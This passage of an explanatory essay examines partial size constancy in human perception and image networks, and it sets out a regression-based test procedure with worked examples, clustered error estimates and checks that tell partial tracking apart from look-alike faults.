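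Green also denies that experience of real properties must be mostly wrong. People judge exact measurements poorly but more abstract features of shape well. In one study, participants marked points on a bumpy surface. They were very inaccurate at finding the points nearest to and farthest from them, which change when the surface turns. They were accurate at finding its ridges and valleys, which belong to the surface. Experience might therefore represent abstract features of the object together with exact properties that depend on the viewpoint, and be mostly right about both.

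Green objects to Thouless properties themselves because paying attention to an object makes it look larger, although neither the object nor the viewpoint has changed. If an object has only one Thouless size from each viewpoint, people must be wrong about its size either when they attend to it or when they don't, which again implies widespread error. Hill could reply that an object has many Thouless sizes from the same viewpoint, and that attention selects one. But then it is hard to see how anyone could misperceive size. In the Jastrow illusion, for example, one of two identical curved shapes looks larger than the other, and that experience would count as correct if the shapes had enough Thouless sizes.

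The same objection applies to a unit in a network. If its response to the box at 8 m rose from 33 to 36 cm when only the lighting changed, it would no longer accurately detect the original mixture. Someone could relabel it a detector of a mixture with β = 0.76 in that light and choose another value for the next. Human judgements would also need a new value for each condition, since the slopes that Holway and Boring measured fell steadily as they removed cues to distance. A label that changes with every condition can never be wrong, but it also can't predict the response in a new condition. Calling the unit a "detector of the mixture" is informative only if a mixture chosen in advance still fits its responses to new objects, distances and cues.

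Green's point about abstract features also applies here. A unit with β = 0.7 is an inaccurate detector of size in metres, because it misestimates the size of every object that is not at the reference distance, but it accurately detects which of two equally distant objects is larger.

How later layers use the unit's response can also favour one name over another. If they use it to distinguish real cars from toy cars, its departures from real size will cause wrong labels, and calling it an inaccurate size detector explains those errors. If they use it only to estimate how prominent an object is in the picture, the same departures may do no harm, and calling it a size detector would wrongly suggest a fault.

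## A test procedure for partial tracking, with a worked example

Suppose we use the imaginary program from the first section, with its tracking coefficient of 0.7 and reference distance of 2 m, to decide whether objects are more than 0.8 m wide. It reports a 1 m box as 0.94 m wide from 2.5 m away and 0.66 m wide from 8 m away, so its answer is correct at the first distance but wrong at the second. The reported width drops below 0.8 m at a distance of about 4.2 m. If all the test pictures are taken from closer than that, the program gets a perfect score for this box.

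A test can miss the fault even if it includes distant objects. It might use 100 pictures of 1 m boxes, 90 of them at 2.5 m and 10 at 8 m, and another 100 of half-metre boxes at the same distances. The program reports the half-metre boxes as 0.47 m wide at 2.5 m and 0.33 m wide at 8 m, so it correctly answers "no" every time. Its overall accuracy is 95%, although every width it reports is too small. The ten errors are all 1 m boxes at 8 m, but they look like ordinary mistakes unless someone sorts the results by distance.

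The following procedure would reveal the fault:

1. Name the real property and the image cues that usually go with it.
2. Make pictures in which the property and the cues vary independently.
3. Record a graded response, such as a size estimate or a difference between class scores.
4. Regress the logarithm of the response on log real size and log distance.
5. Calculate intervals over objects, not over pictures.
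6. Repeat the test with other distances, classes and backgrounds.
7. Compare the result with a baseline that receives only the image cues.

### Making the pictures

For size, the main cue is apparent size, which depends on real size, distance and pose. Li and colleagues write the relation in logarithms, where it becomes a sum:

log apparent size = log real size − log distance + a term for pose + a constant

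Turning a car from its side to its front shortens its image without changing the car's size or distance, so pose has to stay fixed or vary equally in all conditions. Only two of the other three quantities can vary independently.

The simplest design shows every size at every distance. The table gives the imaginary program's reports for such a design, in metres:

| Real width | At 2 m | At 4 m | At 8 m |
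|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 1 m | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 2 m | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.32 |

The 0.5 m box at 2 m, the 1 m box at 4 m and the 2 m box at 8 m have the same apparent size. A program that relied only on apparent size would report the same width for all three, but this one reports 0.50, 0.81 and 1.32 m.

*Independence of Size and Distance in Binocular Vision* used this kind of design with people, crossing five sizes with five distances. The study analysed signed errors, which distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Participants overestimated size overall, especially for small objects and at near distances. Averaging unsigned errors would have hidden both patterns.

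Holding one cue constant can make another vary. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tests how vision-language models represent the number of objects in a picture. In one condition, every object covers 2,500 pixels, so the total area grows with the number of objects. Another condition fixes the total area at 250,000 pixels, so each object shrinks from 10,000 pixels when there are 25 objects to 2,500 when there are 100. Neither condition alone shows that a model responds to number, so the test includes both, along with a condition that controls how far the objects spread out.

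### Recording a graded response

A size estimate in metres is already graded. For a model that answers "yes" or "no", the difference between its scores for the two words gives a graded measure. Min and colleagues converted this difference into a probability, which is easy to interpret but flattens out near 0 and 1. For example, score differences of 4 and 6 give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998. The raw difference is therefore better suited to a regression.

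A choice among many classes can also be treated as a graded response if the classes have a natural order or position. In the colour experiment with 1,600 paints, Flachot and colleagues replaced each chosen label with that paint's position in colour space, so they could distinguish a near miss from a completely wrong answer, which accuracy alone does not do. When they put an object lit by one light in front of a background lit by another, the network's median accuracy fell to zero, but it still often chose a paint close to the correct one. Its error also grew with the difference between the two lights (correlation 0.59), which is good evidence that the network was using the background to estimate the light.

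### Fitting the regression

The equation to fit is

log R = a + b_C log C + b_D log D

where R is the response, C the real size and D the distance. In the table above, doubling the width doubles the report, so b_C = 1. Doubling the distance multiplies the report by 0.81, so b_D = log 0.81 / log 2 = −0.3. The tracking coefficient is 1 + b_D, or 0.7.

Real responses may also drift towards some fixed value M, such as the average size in the training data. Suppose the response is a weighted geometric average of real size, apparent size and M, with weights w_C, w_S and w_M that add up to 1. Then

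b_C = w_C + w_S and b_D = −w_S

and the tracking coefficient, which is the share of real size in the part that responds to the object, becomes

β = w_C / (w_C + w_S) = 1 + b_D/b_C

If b_C is 0.8 and b_D is −0.24, for example, then β is again 0.7, and the fixed value has a weight of 0.2.

Measuring at several distances protects the estimate from a constant bias. If all the program's width estimates were a further 20% too high, its estimate for the 1 m box at 8 m would be 0.79 m. The Thouless ratio at that distance would be 0.83, which is too high. In the regression, the bias changes only the constant a, and β stays at 0.7.

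Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, describes a similar danger in experiments on how people combine cues. Researchers often shift one of two cues by a small amount Δ and measure how far the average response follows. The standard theory gives each cue a weight proportional to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. Under that theory, a bias of

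−Δ × σ_A²/σ_B²

in cue A would exactly cancel the effect of shifting cue B. With equally reliable cues, a bias as large as the shift is enough.

If the logarithmic plot bends, separate coefficients for near and far objects describe the response better than a single one.

### Intervals over objects

A thousand pictures of ten boxes provide more information about those ten boxes than about boxes in general. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni examined the same problem in brain-scan research in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017). An experiment might find that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". To conclude that it responds more to nouns than to verbs, the researchers must allow for differences between individual words. Standard analyses left these differences out, which made the test statistics 50% to 200% too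 high in most of the data sets that Westfall and colleagues reanalysed.

Collecting more responses to the same few items makes the problem worse. In simulations with moderate differences between items, the corrected analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. Rendering more views of the same few objects causes a similar problem for an image classifier.

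*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models in which several questions share a source. The same method suits pictures that share an object. If each object has m pictures and any two of its scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent pictures by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 objects, 50 pictures of each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8. The 1,000 pictures then give as much information as about 93 independent ones.

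The easiest way to get a confidence interval for the tracking coefficient is to fit the regression to each object separately and treat the fitted coefficients as the data. Suppose ten objects, each rendered at several sizes and distances, give coefficients of 0.62, 0.75, 0.70, 0.81, 0.66, 0.73, 0.58, 0.77, 0.69 and 0.69. Their average is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.069. The 95% confidence interval, using the t distribution for ten values, runs from 0.65 to 0.75.

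A mixed-effects model analyses all the pictures together while allowing for differences between objects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model with a separate baseline for each cluster accounts for the same correlations as clustered standard errors, provided the correlation is equal in every cluster. A test of partial tracking should also give each object its own distance slope, because objects may differ in how strongly their reported size depends on distance. With few objects, the usual formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), can produce intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model of the clusters in such cases.

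### Repeating the test and adding a baseline

A coefficient measured under one set of conditions may not hold in others. In the lightness study, Flachot and colleagues found that their network's constancy averaged 0.79 but was much weaker for the lightest of the three test surfaces. Results can also differ between training runs. When they removed the coloured patches from the background in the colour experiment, one copy of the network lost about 20% of its accuracy and a second copy lost 41%, although both had the same architecture and training images.

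If the task is to compare two objects, the test should also swap their roles. Kavšek describes an experiment by Piaget and Lambercier in which children aged five to eight matched a fixed object to adjustable ones at distances of up to about 3 m. The children underestimated the farther object when the fixed one was nearer, and overestimated it when the fixed one was farther. Testing only one arrangement would have led to the wrong conclusion about distance.

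Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on generated pictures of minivans that varied in viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible combinations. By using a method that covers combinations of three settings at a time, the study needed to test only 1,230 of the 18,720, with 16 pictures each.

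The baseline should be a small predictor fitted to measurements of the picture, like the one Ding used for viewing direction. If it receives only apparent size, its coefficient in the crossed design is 0. If it also receives the object's height relative to the horizon, and the camera height never changes, it can recover real size perfectly and its coefficient can reach 1. In that case, a high coefficient for a network proves little, so the camera height should also vary across pictures.

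### Telling partial tracking from its look-alikes

Several other faults can produce reports that lie between the real size and the cue. Each of them leaves a different pattern:

| Explanation | Pattern in the reports | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Partial tracking | One cluster per condition, falling steadily with distance at every real size | Fit the regression |
| Random noise | Wide spread but no slope with distance | Average over many pictures at each distance |
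| Switching between cues | Two clusters, one near the real size and one near the cue, whose average looks partial | Plot individual reports for distant objects |
| Pull towards the training average | Small objects reported as too large and large ones as too small | Change the range of training sizes and see whether the bias moves |
| Loss of pixel detail | Errors grow as the object covers fewer pixels | Match the resolution and see whether the errors disappear |

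Random noise can make any single report look partial, but it averages out. Errors in the recorded distances are a bigger problem because they flatten the slope. If they account for a quarter of the variation in recorded log distance, a true slope of −0.3 appears as −0.225, which raises the estimated coefficient from 0.70 to about 0.78. Rendered scenes avoid this problem because their distances are known exactly.

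**Switching** can produce the same average response as partial tracking. Suppose that, for the 1 m box at 8 m, a program reports the real width in 70% of pictures and 0.25 m, the width suggested by apparent size, in the other 30%. The geometric average is 1^0.7 × 0.25^0.3 = 0.66 m, the same as before, but the program never reports 0.66 m. Scarfe shows that the same holds for people. If they use one cue at a time, choosing each with a probability equal to the weight it would get in averaging, their mean response is the same as if they averaged the cues.

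Individual responses can show whether people combine two sources of information or switch between them. In *A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation*, Laquitaine and Gardner (2018) asked people to estimate the direction of moving dots or the orientation of a pattern. A model that combines the evidence with expectations closely matched the mean and spread of the estimates. But the estimates formed two clusters, one near the direction people expected and one near the evidence, so a model that switches between the two fitted better.

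Switching also makes the responses more variable as the cues move apart, as the model in *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements* predicts. In the box example, the clusters lie at 1 m and 0.8 m when the distance is 2.5 m, close enough for a little noise to merge them, but at 1 m and 0.25 m when the distance is 8 m. If the clusters still overlap, one can fit a model that includes a probability of switching. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* did this for people judging sights and sounds and found an average switching probability of about 0.2, which suggests that the participants mostly combined the two.

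Most image networks give the same output every time for the same picture, so repeating a picture will not reveal switching. The researcher has to vary irrelevant details, such as the background or the box's colour, while keeping the box's size and distance fixed.

**Pull towards the training average** is common because it reduces error. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) found it in several kinds of predictor and proved that the biased predictions can have a lower mean squared error than unbiased ones. Suppose a program averages sizes on a log scale, giving the average training size, 1 m, a weight of 0.3 and the real size a weight of 0.7. It reports a 2 m box as 1.62 m wide, the same as the partial tracker does at 4 m. But it reports a half-metre box as 0.62 m wide, while the partial tracker reports 0.41 m. Its reports also don't change with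 distance. If the test included only large objects, or if the larger objects were also farther away, the two faults would be easy to confuse.

Changing the range separates them too. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, people reproduced time intervals from a short range (450 to 825 milliseconds) or a long one (750 to 1,125). Their responses shifted towards the average of the range they were given. An interval of 750 milliseconds, which belongs to both ranges, would therefore seem shorter in the short range and longer in the long one. The equivalent test for a network is to retrain it, or refit its size readout, on a different range of sizes.

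**Loss of pixel detail** increases with distance, because a distant object covers fewer pixels. The earlier shrink-and-enlarge control can match the resolution by reducing the object in the near pictures to as few pixels as it has in the far ones. If the program still estimates the near box's width as 1 m, lost detail doesn't explain the 0.66 m estimate.

The outcome can differ between models. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) compared models' accuracy on software diagrams that agree with common knowledge and diagrams that contradict it. In eight open models, the accuracy gap stayed at about 33 percentage points when the pictures became four times as large, so a lack of detail was not the cause. In the GPT-5.4 family, the gap was 11.7 points for the smallest pictures and at most about 2 points for larger ones. Most of the 11.7-point gap came from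 the smallest model's trouble with small pictures.

An asymmetry between the effects of enlarging and shrinking is another warning sign. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) scaled pictures of single objects by factors of 1.4 and 0.6 and asked 12 vision-language models for numerical estimates. Shrinking lowered the estimates of two models to about 0.8 of their former value, but enlarging didn't change the median estimate of any model. Lost detail, or some other effect of small pictures, fits this pattern better than partial reliance on apparent size, which should also have raised the estimates for the enlarged pictures by roughly 15%.

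It is worth simulating the whole experiment before making any pictures, as Scarfe recommends. The researcher generates artificial reports from a partial tracker and from each look-alike, runs the planned analysis on them, and counts how often it identifies the right source. If it often fails, the design needs more objects or a wider range of distances.

### Testing a classifier that reports no size

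A plain classifier needs a readout that depends on size, such as one that distinguishes toy vehicles from full-size ones. ImageNet has no class for toy cars, so the researcher would fit a probe on the classifier's features to give full-size vehicles a positive score and toys a negative score.

A car 4 m long and a toy 8 cm long can't usefully appear at the same distances. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the car seen from the side at 40 m is 100 pixels long, while the toy would be 2 pixels long. The solution is to cross real size with apparent size instead, and to choose each distance to fit. The toy is 100 pixels long at 0.8 m and 25 pixels long at 3.2 m, and the car has the same apparent lengths at 40 m and 160 m. The equation for the score L becomes

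L = a + c_C log C + c_S log S

where S is now the apparent length in pixels. The tracking coefficient is c_C/(c_C + c_S), so the arbitrary scale of the scores cancels out.

The table shows imaginary scores for c_C = 1.4 and c_S = 0.6, which give a coefficient of 0.7:

| Vehicle | 100 pixels long | 25 pixels long |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, 8 cm | −2.5 | −3.3 |
| Large model car, 60 cm | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Full-size car, 4 m | +3.0 | +2.1 |

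The readout correctly classifies every picture of the toy and the full-size car, so a test with only those two objects would show 100% accuracy. The 60 cm model exposes the fault, because the readout classifies it as a full-size car when it looks large and as a toy when it looks small. The regression detects the same fault from the toy and full-size car scores alone.

All three vehicles should come from the same three-dimensional model, or the probe could recognise toys by their thick plastic edges. The surroundings must keep their natural scale, since they are then the only cue to real size. Each vehicle should appear on both roads and indoor floors, because the probe could otherwise learn that cars on carpets are toys. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) found that the classifiers of the time recognised objects that are large in reality more accurately, even when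 all objects covered the same share of the picture. It suggested distinctive backgrounds as one of two explanations.

No one seems to have published this test for a plain classifier. Even a clear result would apply only to the features and the probe together, and only within the range the probe covers.

### What a null result can rule out

If the regression gives a distance slope of zero, what that rules out depends on the interval for b_D. If b_C is close to 1 and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.04, coefficients below about 0.96 are unlikely for the objects and distances tested. If the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.4, the result is compatible with the imaginary program's slope of −0.3 and rules out very little.

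A zero slope is evidence of constancy only if the response also increases with real size. When *Ill-Posed by Design* enlarged its pictures, the estimates did not change, which ruled out a simple readout of apparent size. But a model that recognised the object and answered with a typical value for its category would also have given the same estimates. In the regression, b_C and b_D are both near zero within each category for such a model.

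The manipulation may also fail to reach the network, because most models resize and crop pictures first, which can erase a small change. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026), which studies models that control robots, therefore checks that the differences between its pictures survive each model's preprocessing. It does this without looking at the models' responses, so the choice of pictures can't favour the expected result.

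When a test finds partial tracking, the network may still contain more accurate information than its answers show. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, probes could recover the correct order of two objects from the models' visual features even when the models answered wrongly. Strengthening that signal inside the models corrected some of their answers. The coefficient measured from a model's answers can therefore be lower than the one measured from its features.

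### The dispute over artificial pictures

Researchers have argued for decades about whether artificial stimuli can measure constancy. Hatfield discusses the psychologist Zygmunt Pizlo's objection to using ellipses in research on shape. Pizlo argues that such experiments study ambiguity, not constancy, because many different ellipses can project the same image. He would use rectangles and tell participants that the shapes are rectangles. Once a shape is known to be a rectangle, its image is enough to determine its proportions and slant.

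Hatfield replies that this is why many experimenters avoid rectangles. Participants could assume that a shape is a rectangle and work out the answer without relying on how it looks. Ellipses vary continuously, so there is no standard shape to guess. Pizlo wants to measure recovery of the real shape by any means, including background assumptions, while Hatfield wants to measure how the shape appears.

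A test of image networks faces the same choice between familiar and plain objects. A network can estimate a car's size from its category. A plain box can be any size, so the network has to use the scene. Testing with both would show how much the familiar category contributes.

Computer-generated images can also contain unintended cues. Flachot and colleagues trained new copies of their lightness network on scenes rendered by ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light. This method leaves more grainy noise in shadows, so the noise indicates how strong the light is. The new networks reached a Thouless ratio of 0.97, and removing the shadows from the floor lowered it only to 0.95. When the researchers removed every intended cue to the light, which should have made success impossible, the ratio was 0.07, small but significantly above zero. People didn't benefit from the noise. Without the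 test that removed all intended cues, the networks' near-perfect constancy could have been mistaken for an understanding of light and shadow.

Pictures from image generators are a poor substitute for rendered scenes when the property being tested is size. Asking a generator for a "small" or "huge" minivan, as the study of rare subgroups did, doesn't set the vehicle's length in metres. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that generators tend to draw small objects too large and large objects too small, so the sizes in the pictures would themselves be biased towards the average.

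Artificial pictures are useful because ordinary photographs rarely separate the real property from its cues, which is why counter-cue questions were so scarce in the benchmarks that Min and colleagues examined. A rendered scene with a toy car close to the camera is unusual but physically possible, unlike a picture with its shadows removed, so the unusual combination of size and distance is the only reason a network should fail on it. A smaller set of photographs with measured distances can then show whether the result carries over to real scenes. The result carried over in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, where misleading cues shifted the models' judgements in the same direction in rendered scenes and in real photographs.
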